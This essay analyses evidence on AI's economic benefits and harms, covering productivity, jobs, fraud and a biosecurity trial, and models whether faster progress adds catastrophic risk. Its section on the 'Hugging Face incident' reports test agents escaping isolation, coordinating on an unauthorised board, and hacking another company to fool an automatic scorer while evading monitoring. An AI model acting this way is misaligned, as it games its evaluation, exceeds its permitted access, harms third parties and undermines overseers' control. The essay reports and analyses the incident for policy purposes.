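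Another problem is that the question asks each person to give up AI alone. A student might want a lot of money to quit while her classmates keep using it, even if the whole class would be just as well off without it. The survey would count her fear of falling behind as a benefit. I trust the total less than the pattern of large benefits for some users and small ones for many.

### Programmers with and without AI

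Programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work, so researchers have studied them more closely than most other workers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment. In it, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

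METR, which ran that trial, started another in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now appeared to save returning developers 18 percent of their time and new recruits 4 percent (METR, 2026), but neither result is clearly different from zero. For the returning developers, the likely range ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, probably partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than measured.

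AI can speed up work more than it raises the work's value. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median reported gains in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. One reason is that people spend some of the time they save on things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as an interactive dashboard for data that hardly needs one. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew that people had overestimated their gains in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could also check the public work of two people who had claimed at least tenfold gains, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

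Company records avoid the problem of self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21 pull requests a month to 44.

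Not all of that increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

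The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company gave its staff unlimited access to AI, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

The extra code created more work for other people. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent as the company handed more reviewing to AI. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality had not collapsed. But *Vibe Coding* reports data from the vendor Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. Undone changes are a crude measure of quality, so the company in He's study could have had the same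 problems without the study detecting them.

### Why the gains shrink on the way to the economy

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may use it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

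| Stage of production | Output with AI, relative to output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI appears to have transformed programming if we count lines of code, but finished releases rose by only 30 percent, and even that may overstate AI's effect. Developers who adopted Docker, which is not an AI tool, made 23 percent more commits afterwards. Docker may have helped them, but people also tend to pick up new tools when they are about to be busy. A bias of that size would matter little next to a 180 percent rise in commits, but it could account for much of a 30 percent rise in releases.

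Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a weak-link model. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further work, such as reviewing the code or deciding what to release. If AI multiplies the earlier output by *A* while people put in the same effort as before, the next stage grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* measures how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and *σ* measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. They estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is one half, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, which is about the most that any amount of code can add. The gain shrinks again at each later stage.

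The model holds human effort fixed, which is too pessimistic if people who write less code have more time to review it. The model also implies that a tool that helps at a late stage can do more good than a far more impressive tool that only writes code.

Released software benefits people only if they use it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but that total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

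For the whole US economy, the usual measure is labour productivity, the value of output per hour worked. It rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle.

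*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that most of the difference comes from changes in staffing rather than AI. Companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let their workforces shrink, which raises output per hour without any new technology. If AI were responsible, productivity growth should have sped up most in the industries most exposed to it, but none of six measures of exposure predicted where growth sped up. A separate measure of productivity, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, grew only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

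The Kansas City Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, found that productivity grew faster in industries with more AI adoption between late 2023 and mid-2025. But adoption explained only a small share of the change in national productivity growth.

CSIS's industry data stops in 2024, before coding agents became common, so it can't rule out an effect since then. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent while hours rose slightly, so the economy doesn't seem to be merely shedding workers, though this is only one quarter of preliminary data. Nobody has yet shown that AI raised productivity across the economy, and the weak-link model gives a reason to expect little overall gain even if the gains in coding are real. These statistics would also hardly reflect the help people get at home from free chatbots.

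### Medicine and science

Randomised trials are a good way to establish medical benefits, and AI has done well in some. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 80,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of an AI system that picked out the riskier scans for double reading. In the first results, published in 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do with AI.

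The saved time is a clear benefit. Finding more cancers is a benefit only if earlier treatment helps those women, since some tumours would never have harmed them. A follow-up in 2026 found that cancers discovered between screenings were no more common with AI, so the lighter workload did not seem to cause more tumours to be missed.

The second case is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's biological target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was small, and it couldn't show whether chemists without AI would have found an equally good drug, or how much longer it would have taken them.

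In science, the best-established benefit is probably AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Claims about general-purpose models need more care. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about. The search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics.

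A stronger case came in January 2026, when the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI tools had solved another Erdős problem more or less on their own. A computer had checked the proof, so its correctness was not in doubt. Most claims are harder to verify. When a company announces a discovery by its own model, outsiders need to check the result and find out how much of the work people had already done. Until then, the claim may be promising, but it shouldn't be counted as a benefit. Even a correct proof may take decades to become useful in practice, if it ever does.

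### New models or wider use

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't settle whether AI companies should build more capable models quickly. That depends on which kinds of AI produced the benefits. The mammogram reader, the drug-design software and AlphaFold are narrow systems, each built for a particular kind of problem. We would probably still have them if general-purpose models had improved more slowly.

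The evidence on chatbots is mixed. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the estimated consumer surplus grew by $56 billion. About $31 billion of that came from a higher value per user, $20 billion from additional users, and the rest from the two combined. Better models probably helped raise the value per user, but practice and new habits may have too. From March to July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the surplus grew only because more people used AI. The value per user fell slightly, even though frontier models kept improving. A small fall between two surveys could easily be noise, but there is no sign that the newest models made AI much more valuable to the average user.

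The best evidence that improvements in frontier models matter comes from programming. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted the coding tool Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their output was stable for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. There was no such rise among early users of automatic code completion in 2022, whose tool kept the same underlying model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the growing gains came more from better models than from practice.

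However, the rise after Opus 4.5 covers only a few weeks, because the model came out in November 2025 and their data ends in December. He and colleagues had data until April 2026 and found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use of AI. They couldn't tie the gains to particular models, because a fake release date in August 2025, a month without a new model, seemed to raise output as much as the real ones. Better models may still have helped, since developers were using AI more and more as the models improved. Given METR's first trial, I think the coding gains of 2026 would have been much smaller with the models of early 2025, but no study has cleanly separated the effect of better models from that of greater use.

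People who want to slow the development of more powerful AI models point out that existing tools would remain available. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026) argues that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do now. She expects businesses would keep finding new uses for them and says we have "barely scratched the surface".

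The studies of programmers support her on this. He's company gave its staff unlimited AI and still needed ten months to double its output per developer, and much of the code that AI writes never becomes a product. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as three separate stages. They cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The answers depended heavily on the wording of the questions, but a gap of 69 years suggests that many researchers expect deployment to lag far behind capability.

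One reply is that the largest benefits may require abilities that no AI system has yet. If Amodei is right that AI could soon cure most major diseases, slower progress at the frontier could delay those cures, and people who could have been saved would die in the meantime. The trials so far don't show whether cures will depend on frontier models or on narrower systems like the ones that have already helped.

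The weak-link model also implies that an AI that writes still more code will add little, but one that can be trusted to review the code and decide what to build would remove the bottleneck. Building such an AI might take a further advance at the frontier.

At He's company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Many people who could benefit from AI will never be able to spend that much, so they need existing capabilities to become cheaper. The research that lowers costs often also advances the frontier, though companies could in principle work on cost alone. Rodriguez compares this research to a more efficient engine, which lets a car go faster on the same tank of fuel. A slowdown that left this research unrestricted might not slow the frontier much, and one that restricted it would also keep today's AI expensive for longer.

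## Counting the harms so far and striking a balance

Claims of harm need the same kind of evidence as claims of benefit. For a harm, that means measuring the loss and comparing it with what would have happened without AI. Economists who study jobs have good measurements but disagree about the comparison. Researchers who study fraud, or distress among chatbot users, often have neither.

### Young people looking for work

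In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have employed 110 young people for every 100 in 2022. They employed 89, a shortfall of 19 percent:

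1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, so there is no sign of mass unemployment. Companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but didn't dismiss more of them than from other jobs. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them.

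Exposed jobs made up 57 percent of the age group's employment in 2022. If AI caused the whole gap, it reduced the group's employment by about 12 jobs for every 100 held then. This estimate is probably too high, because some people who couldn't find an exposed job will have taken a different kind of job, which raises employment in the comparison group.

The bigger dispute is over the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

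| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half, and what remains is not clearly different from zero. The job market for graduates may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people acquire at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. A similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree suggests that AI is a cause. But the exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged around the pandemic, and the gap is wider in ADP's records than in national surveys.

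SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30 that year, so any effect that began earlier probably had another cause at first. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several prominent studies of the same design, which match a measure of exposure to AI with employment records. Such studies can show that two trends move together but not that one caused the other, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. The gap is real and kept widening long after interest rates peaked, but AI could account for most of it or very little.

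### Fraud, hacking and distress

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of his colleagues. Such cases are easy to find, but their total losses are hard to calculate. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2024, a third more than the year before, but it did not separate the crimes that depended on AI. Criminals impersonated executives long before they had AI. The press often quotes a figure of $40 billion a year in AI-enabled fraud, but this is a projection for 2027 by the consultancy Deloitte.

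Much of the evidence on hacking comes from AI companies' reports on the misuse of their own products. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude to extort money from at least 17 organisations. Three months later it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. These reports leave out any misuse the companies didn't notice, and outsiders can check little of their content.

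Harm to vulnerable chatbot users has led to several lawsuits. The families of two American teenagers who died by suicide, Sewell Setzer in 2024 and Adam Raine in 2025, sued Character.AI and OpenAI, alleging that the companies' chatbots had contributed to the deaths. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But about 5 percent of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so many of these users would have been in distress anyway. The estimate is a rough guide to how many people depend on the chatbot responding well, but it doesn't measure how many users there are whose distress it worsened.

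Experiments haven't settled whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier. In a four-week OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people, heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

Slower progress at the frontier would do little to reduce most of these harms. Swindlers don't need the newest model, and how a chatbot responds to a desperate teenager depends on how the company designed and tested it. Slower progress would do more to limit hacking, because better models can break into better-defended systems.

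### A trial with laboratory beginners

AI could also help people make biological weapons. No one has documented such an attack, so researchers have tested whether AI gives people the necessary skills. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use the internet and the leading chatbots, with safety filters off, and the other half to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus.

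The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with chatbots also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Still, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

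The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't give beginners a very large boost, though a modest boost is still likely. It can't rule out a larger boost for trained biologists, who are better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes. Its results are also quickly becoming outdated, since by November 2026 the longest time horizon of any model was more than ten times that of GPT-5, one of the newest models in the trial.

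### The Hugging Face incident

The incident that helped change Amodei's mind began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI meant the AI agents to work separately, on isolated computers without internet access. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages, reach the internet and break into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's.

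OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. According to the summary in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they could already produce by cheating. This contradicted the usual story that the agents had gone looking for the answers to their test. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

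OpenAI adds that the effort was pointless because its version of the scorer lacked the check the agents were trying to get around. It also found that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93 percent were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. They also read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. No one was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal.

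The dates matter more than the damage for judging the pace of AI. The first agent left a note on the message board on 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of the activity in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, ten weeks after the first note and four days after Hugging Face had reported the attack publicly. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about half in ten weeks.

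This incident shows that by the summer of 2026, AI agents with weakened safeguards could carry out such an attack without help, but a single incident can't show how fast capabilities are growing. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and expects models from other developers, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Its investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, so the behaviour was not simply a fluke. Axios notes that, in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

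In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) instead sees ordinary negligence. She argues that OpenAI turned off its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another company to harm. In her view, the evidence shows "ordinary firms that cut corners", and calling the models unstoppable also advertises them. She would rather have mandatory incident reports, independent audits and liability for damage than a legal power to switch AI systems off.

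Several security experts agree with her about the cause. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, Kyle Ryan of the start-up Pensar called the attack "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". The agents used old methods and were easy to notice. Hugging Face's software detected them but did not alert a person forcefully enough. Ryan was impressed by the agents' endurance, as they took 17,600 actions in four and a half days. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus points out that the safeguards missing from the test might have prevented the attack, so the attack showed roughly how bad things could get. Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, still found it disconcerting.

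Klonick wrote a month before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. The missed alarms they describe strengthen her case, as does OpenAI's estimate that the safeguards on its public products can make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. But OpenAI also reports that the agents discovered and combined several previously unknown flaws. That is hard to describe as walking through an open door, though OpenAI has an interest in stressing these discoveries.

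The two readings are compatible. The damage from a lapse depends on both how careless the company was and how capable its models are. The same carelessness would have mattered little in 2023, because models then couldn't have exploited it. If companies remain equally careless while their models improve, each lapse becomes more dangerous. The incident therefore supports slowing down only if companies will learn to avoid ordinary mistakes more slowly than their models improve.

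### What people say about the pace

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63 percent of adults said it was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said at about the right pace, 2 percent said too slowly and 16 percent weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 percent chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", leaving hardly anyone unsure. The share who chose "too fast" was almost the same in both polls, so people without a firm view may lean towards the other two answers when pressed, though opinion may also have changed in the eight months between the polls.

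The split by party is less stable than the overall result. YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, in a poll that ended on 1 June. In the October poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought so. President Trump spoke out against slowing down between the two polls, which may have moved some of his supporters, but differences between the polls themselves could also explain the change.

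The wording of poll questions also matters. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks over rapid progress that keeps the country ahead of rivals like China, but few people would say they oppose being careful. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51 percent of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people can be surprised by progress and still be pleased with it.

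Rodriguez takes the answer "too fast" to mean that the public wants to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) supports her reading. In its September survey of 2,051 adults, the most common preference was to slow AI development, and very few people wanted to stop it. But most respondents also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down too or the American lead is large enough to give some of it up. Asking people whether AI is moving too fast doesn't make them choose between these goals or say how long they would wait for a new medicine.

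Public opinion is also a poor measure of how fast AI is progressing. In 2023, when the best model had a time horizon of a few minutes, 72 percent of voters already wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. It was 52 percent again in June 2026, although the time horizon had grown more than a hundredfold in between.

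People view AI's effect on their own lives more favorably than its effect on society. In Fox News' November 2025 poll, *How do voters feel about AI?*, half of the 1,005 voters called AI a good thing in their daily lives, but only 37 percent called it good for society. Among those with jobs, 51 percent thought it was good for their current job and 43 percent thought it was good for their long-term career. The answers about daily life and society are consistent, because a tool can help the person who uses it and still harm other people.

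Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 51 percent of American adults don't use chatbots at all. They have little first-hand knowledge of what AI can do, but they can still lose a job to it or fall for a fake phone call. Some of the worry may also be about who controls AI rather than how fast it advances, since only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use it responsibly (Gallup, 2026). Governments should care what people want, and polls are good evidence of that, but they are weak evidence of how large the risks are.

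Experts, who know more about the technology, agree less. In the survey where AI researchers forecast when machines would outperform people, they also said which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate than the current one, 27 percent the current rate and 38 percent a faster one. They answered in late 2023, before progress sped up, so progress since then may have been faster than those who chose "somewhat faster" wanted. The July 2026 open letter can't replace the survey, because its signatories chose to sign and nobody counted the colleagues who read it and disagreed.

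### Why catastrophes need a separate line

Researchers can improve their estimate of an observed harm by more closely studying the people it affected. A catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to study, so we have to guess its probability and severity. If we add the two kinds of harm together, most of the total may be guesswork, even though it looks like a measurement.

The balance of observed effects so far is probably positive. Stanford estimates the surplus for American users alone at $183 billion a year. Even if AI had caused every internet crime reported to the FBI in 2024, the losses would have been less than a tenth of that. The missing jobs might be a larger loss. To use invented numbers, if AI had deprived a million young people of jobs paying $40,000 a year and none of them had found other work, they would have lost $40 billion a year, still well below the estimated gain.

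This conclusion is no more reliable than the surplus estimate, and we can't count deaths in it unless we decide how many dollars' worth of convenience would make up for one death.

Years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the chance of one were 20 percent a year, there would still be a 41 percent chance of going four years without one (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). We can also learn little about the present danger from the years since ChatGPT came out, because the early models couldn't have caused a catastrophe.

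### A break-even chance

We can still ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be to cancel the benefits. Let *B* be the yearly surplus from AI, *C* the cost of the event and *p* its chance per year. The expected balance for a year is

*B* − *pC*

which is zero when *p* = *B*/*C*. With a surplus of $100 billion and an event that costs $500 billion, the break-even chance is 20 percent a year, or about 1.8 percent a month. At that rate, an event would happen once every five years on average and destroy five years' worth of surplus. If the chance is any higher, the balance is negative.

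Both inputs are illustrative. The surplus is a round number below the Stanford estimate. The cost is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which is how much damage Amodei fears a swarm of agents in control of the internet could do. Other inputs give very different answers.

| Yearly surplus | Cost of the event | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| $183 billion | $500 billion | 37% |
| $100 billion | $500 billion | 20% |
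| $60 billion | $500 billion | 12% |
| $100 billion | $2 trillion | 5% |
| $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1% |

The third row is the $100 billion surplus after subtracting the invented $40 billion for lost jobs.

The Stanford figure covers only American users, but a collapse of the internet would hurt everyone, so the comparison should use the worldwide surplus, which is larger. The formula also treats a 20 percent chance of losing $500 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 billion, whereas most people consider the gamble worse, which is why they buy insurance. Finally, the formula assumes that the world recovers and AI stays useful, so human extinction needs a different method.

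The hardest number to find is *p*, the yearly chance of a $500 billion event. Amodei attaches no probability to his warning. Two people who agree about every benefit and harm observed so far will reach opposite verdicts on present AI if one thinks *p* is 2 percent and the other thinks it is 30 percent.

### Who gains, who loses and what comes next

A positive total means that the winners gain more than the losers lose, so the winners could in principle compensate them, but so far they mostly haven't. The estimated surplus goes largely to a minority of heavy users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found flat or rising employment, especially among experienced workers, where people mainly use AI to support their work. The missing jobs would have gone to people in their early twenties. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run its test. A catastrophe would also harm people who have never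 used a chatbot.

In Fox News' December poll, 44 percent of voters thought AI would increase income inequality over the next five years, and 20 percent thought AI would reduce it.

Nor does a positive total settle whether the next gain in capability is worth having. Suppose present AI yields $100 billion a year, with a 2 percent yearly chance of a $500 billion event. The expected balance is $90 billion. The next models add $20 billion in surplus but raise the chance to 8 percent:

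120 − 0.08 × 500 = 80

The benefits of AI as a whole still exceed its harms by $80 billion, but the new models have made the world $10 billion a year worse off. They would be worth having only if they raised the chance by less than four percentage points.

A new model can also turn a negative balance positive. If the yearly chance were 25 percent, the balance for present AI would be minus $25 billion. A new model that added only $5 billion in surplus, but helped defenders repair enough flaws to cut the chance to 15 percent, would raise the balance to plus $30 billion.

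## Working out whether speed itself adds risk

If a new AI model makes a catastrophe more likely, delaying it may only postpone the danger. A delay can even add to the danger, because the world then spends longer with the dangerous models it already has.

*Existential Risk and Economic Growth* presents an early model by Leopold Aschenbrenner of how growth affects the risk of extinction. The model reminded one commenter of the question of whether to walk or run in the rain. Someone crossing a yard in falling rain gets less wet by running, because she spends less time in it. The commenter then imagined that the drops hung motionless in the air, so that she would hit the same ones at any speed. We could add puddles, which splash her more when she runs.

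### State, step and rate risk

State risk builds up with each month that the world spends at a given level of capability. Nuclear arsenals are a familiar example, since every year with them brings another chance of war. For AI, the economist Li Gan points in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) to models already in use, which can act against their developers' intentions and have more chances to do so the longer people use them.

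Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however fast that gain is made. An example is training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, an invention that destroys civilisation. Drawing faster would bring out a black ball sooner, but it wouldn't add any to the urn.

Rate risk is the extra risk that a given gain in capability carries when it comes faster. Suppose a company trains two new models in the same month, and an engineer misses a flaw in one because she is busy with the other. If the company had trained them six months apart, she would have caught the flaw.

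A single technology can pose all three kinds of risk. In a virology laboratory, stored samples could leak on any day, each new experiment could create something dangerous, and a rushed team makes more mistakes per experiment.

### Adding up the hazard

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) turns these ideas into a model. The model covers only existential catastrophes, which kill everyone or do equally complete and permanent damage. It starts with the hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet.

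Over a short period, the chance of survival is one minus the hazard times the length of the period. To survive many periods, the world has to survive each of them, so the chances multiply. As the periods get shorter, the product approaches

chance of survival = *e*^(−*X*)

where *X* is the hazard summed over time. For example, a hazard of 2 percent a year for three years, followed by 5 percent a year for two years, gives *X* = 0.16 and an 85 percent chance of survival.

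To see what speed does, we can sum over capability levels instead of dates. If progress passes through a level at speed *v*, it takes 1/*v* years to gain one unit of capability there. Each level therefore contributes its hazard divided by the speed at which progress passes it:

*X* = ∫ *h*(*A*)/*v*(*A*) d*A*

*A* is the capability level, *h* is the hazard at that level, and the integral sums over all levels. If the hazard depends only on the level, all the risk is state risk, and doubling the speed halves *X*.

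This can be hard to believe for someone living through it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world spends ten years at a level with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, then ten years at a level with a hazard of 2 percent a year, and is safe after that. *X* is 0.21, which means a 19 percent chance of catastrophe. At twice the speed, the world spends five years at each level, and the chance falls to 10 percent. But all of that risk now comes in the first ten years, which carried a risk of only 1 percent at the slower speed. Someone who looks only ten years ahead will therefore see the risk grow tenfold, even though the total risk has nearly halved.

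In slides for a talk on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) suggest that this effect can make growth look riskier than it is. They also concede that caring about the short term can be a reason to slow down. Someone who mainly wants her children to reach adulthood could reasonably prefer the slower path in this example, even though humanity has a better chance on the faster one.

The hazard may also depend on speed. Suppose it is proportional to *v*^*ζ*, where the exponent *ζ* (zeta) describes how strongly the hazard responds to speed. After dividing by *v*, each level's contribution is proportional to *v*^(*ζ* − 1).

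| *ζ* | Hazard at double speed | Time at each level | Total risk *X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk) | unchanged | half | half |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | half | 0.7 times |
| 1 (step risk) | 2 times | half | unchanged |
| 2 (rate risk) | 4 times | half | 2 times |

Faster progress therefore raises the total risk only if the risk per year rises more than in proportion to speed. Showing that a faster year is more dangerous isn't enough. If each step of progress carries a fixed risk, doubling the speed doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same.

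Gan applies the same accounting to AI, using judgments from the AI Futures Project. In his scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of it. He assumes that half of the hazard is state risk and half is step risk. He then considers a rule that would stretch the 18 months to 30 by limiting the computing power for AI research. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the steps would be just as dangerous and the world would spend longer at each level.

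### The safest speed

When a technology carries both state risk and rate risk, going too slowly and going too fast are both dangerous. Suppose AI has to cross 10 units of capability at a constant speed of *v* units a year. State risk is 0.01 a year, which comes to 0.01/*v* per unit. Rate risk is 0.0004 × *v* per unit. (All of these inputs are invented.) The total is

*X* = 10 × (0.01/*v* + 0.0004 × *v*)

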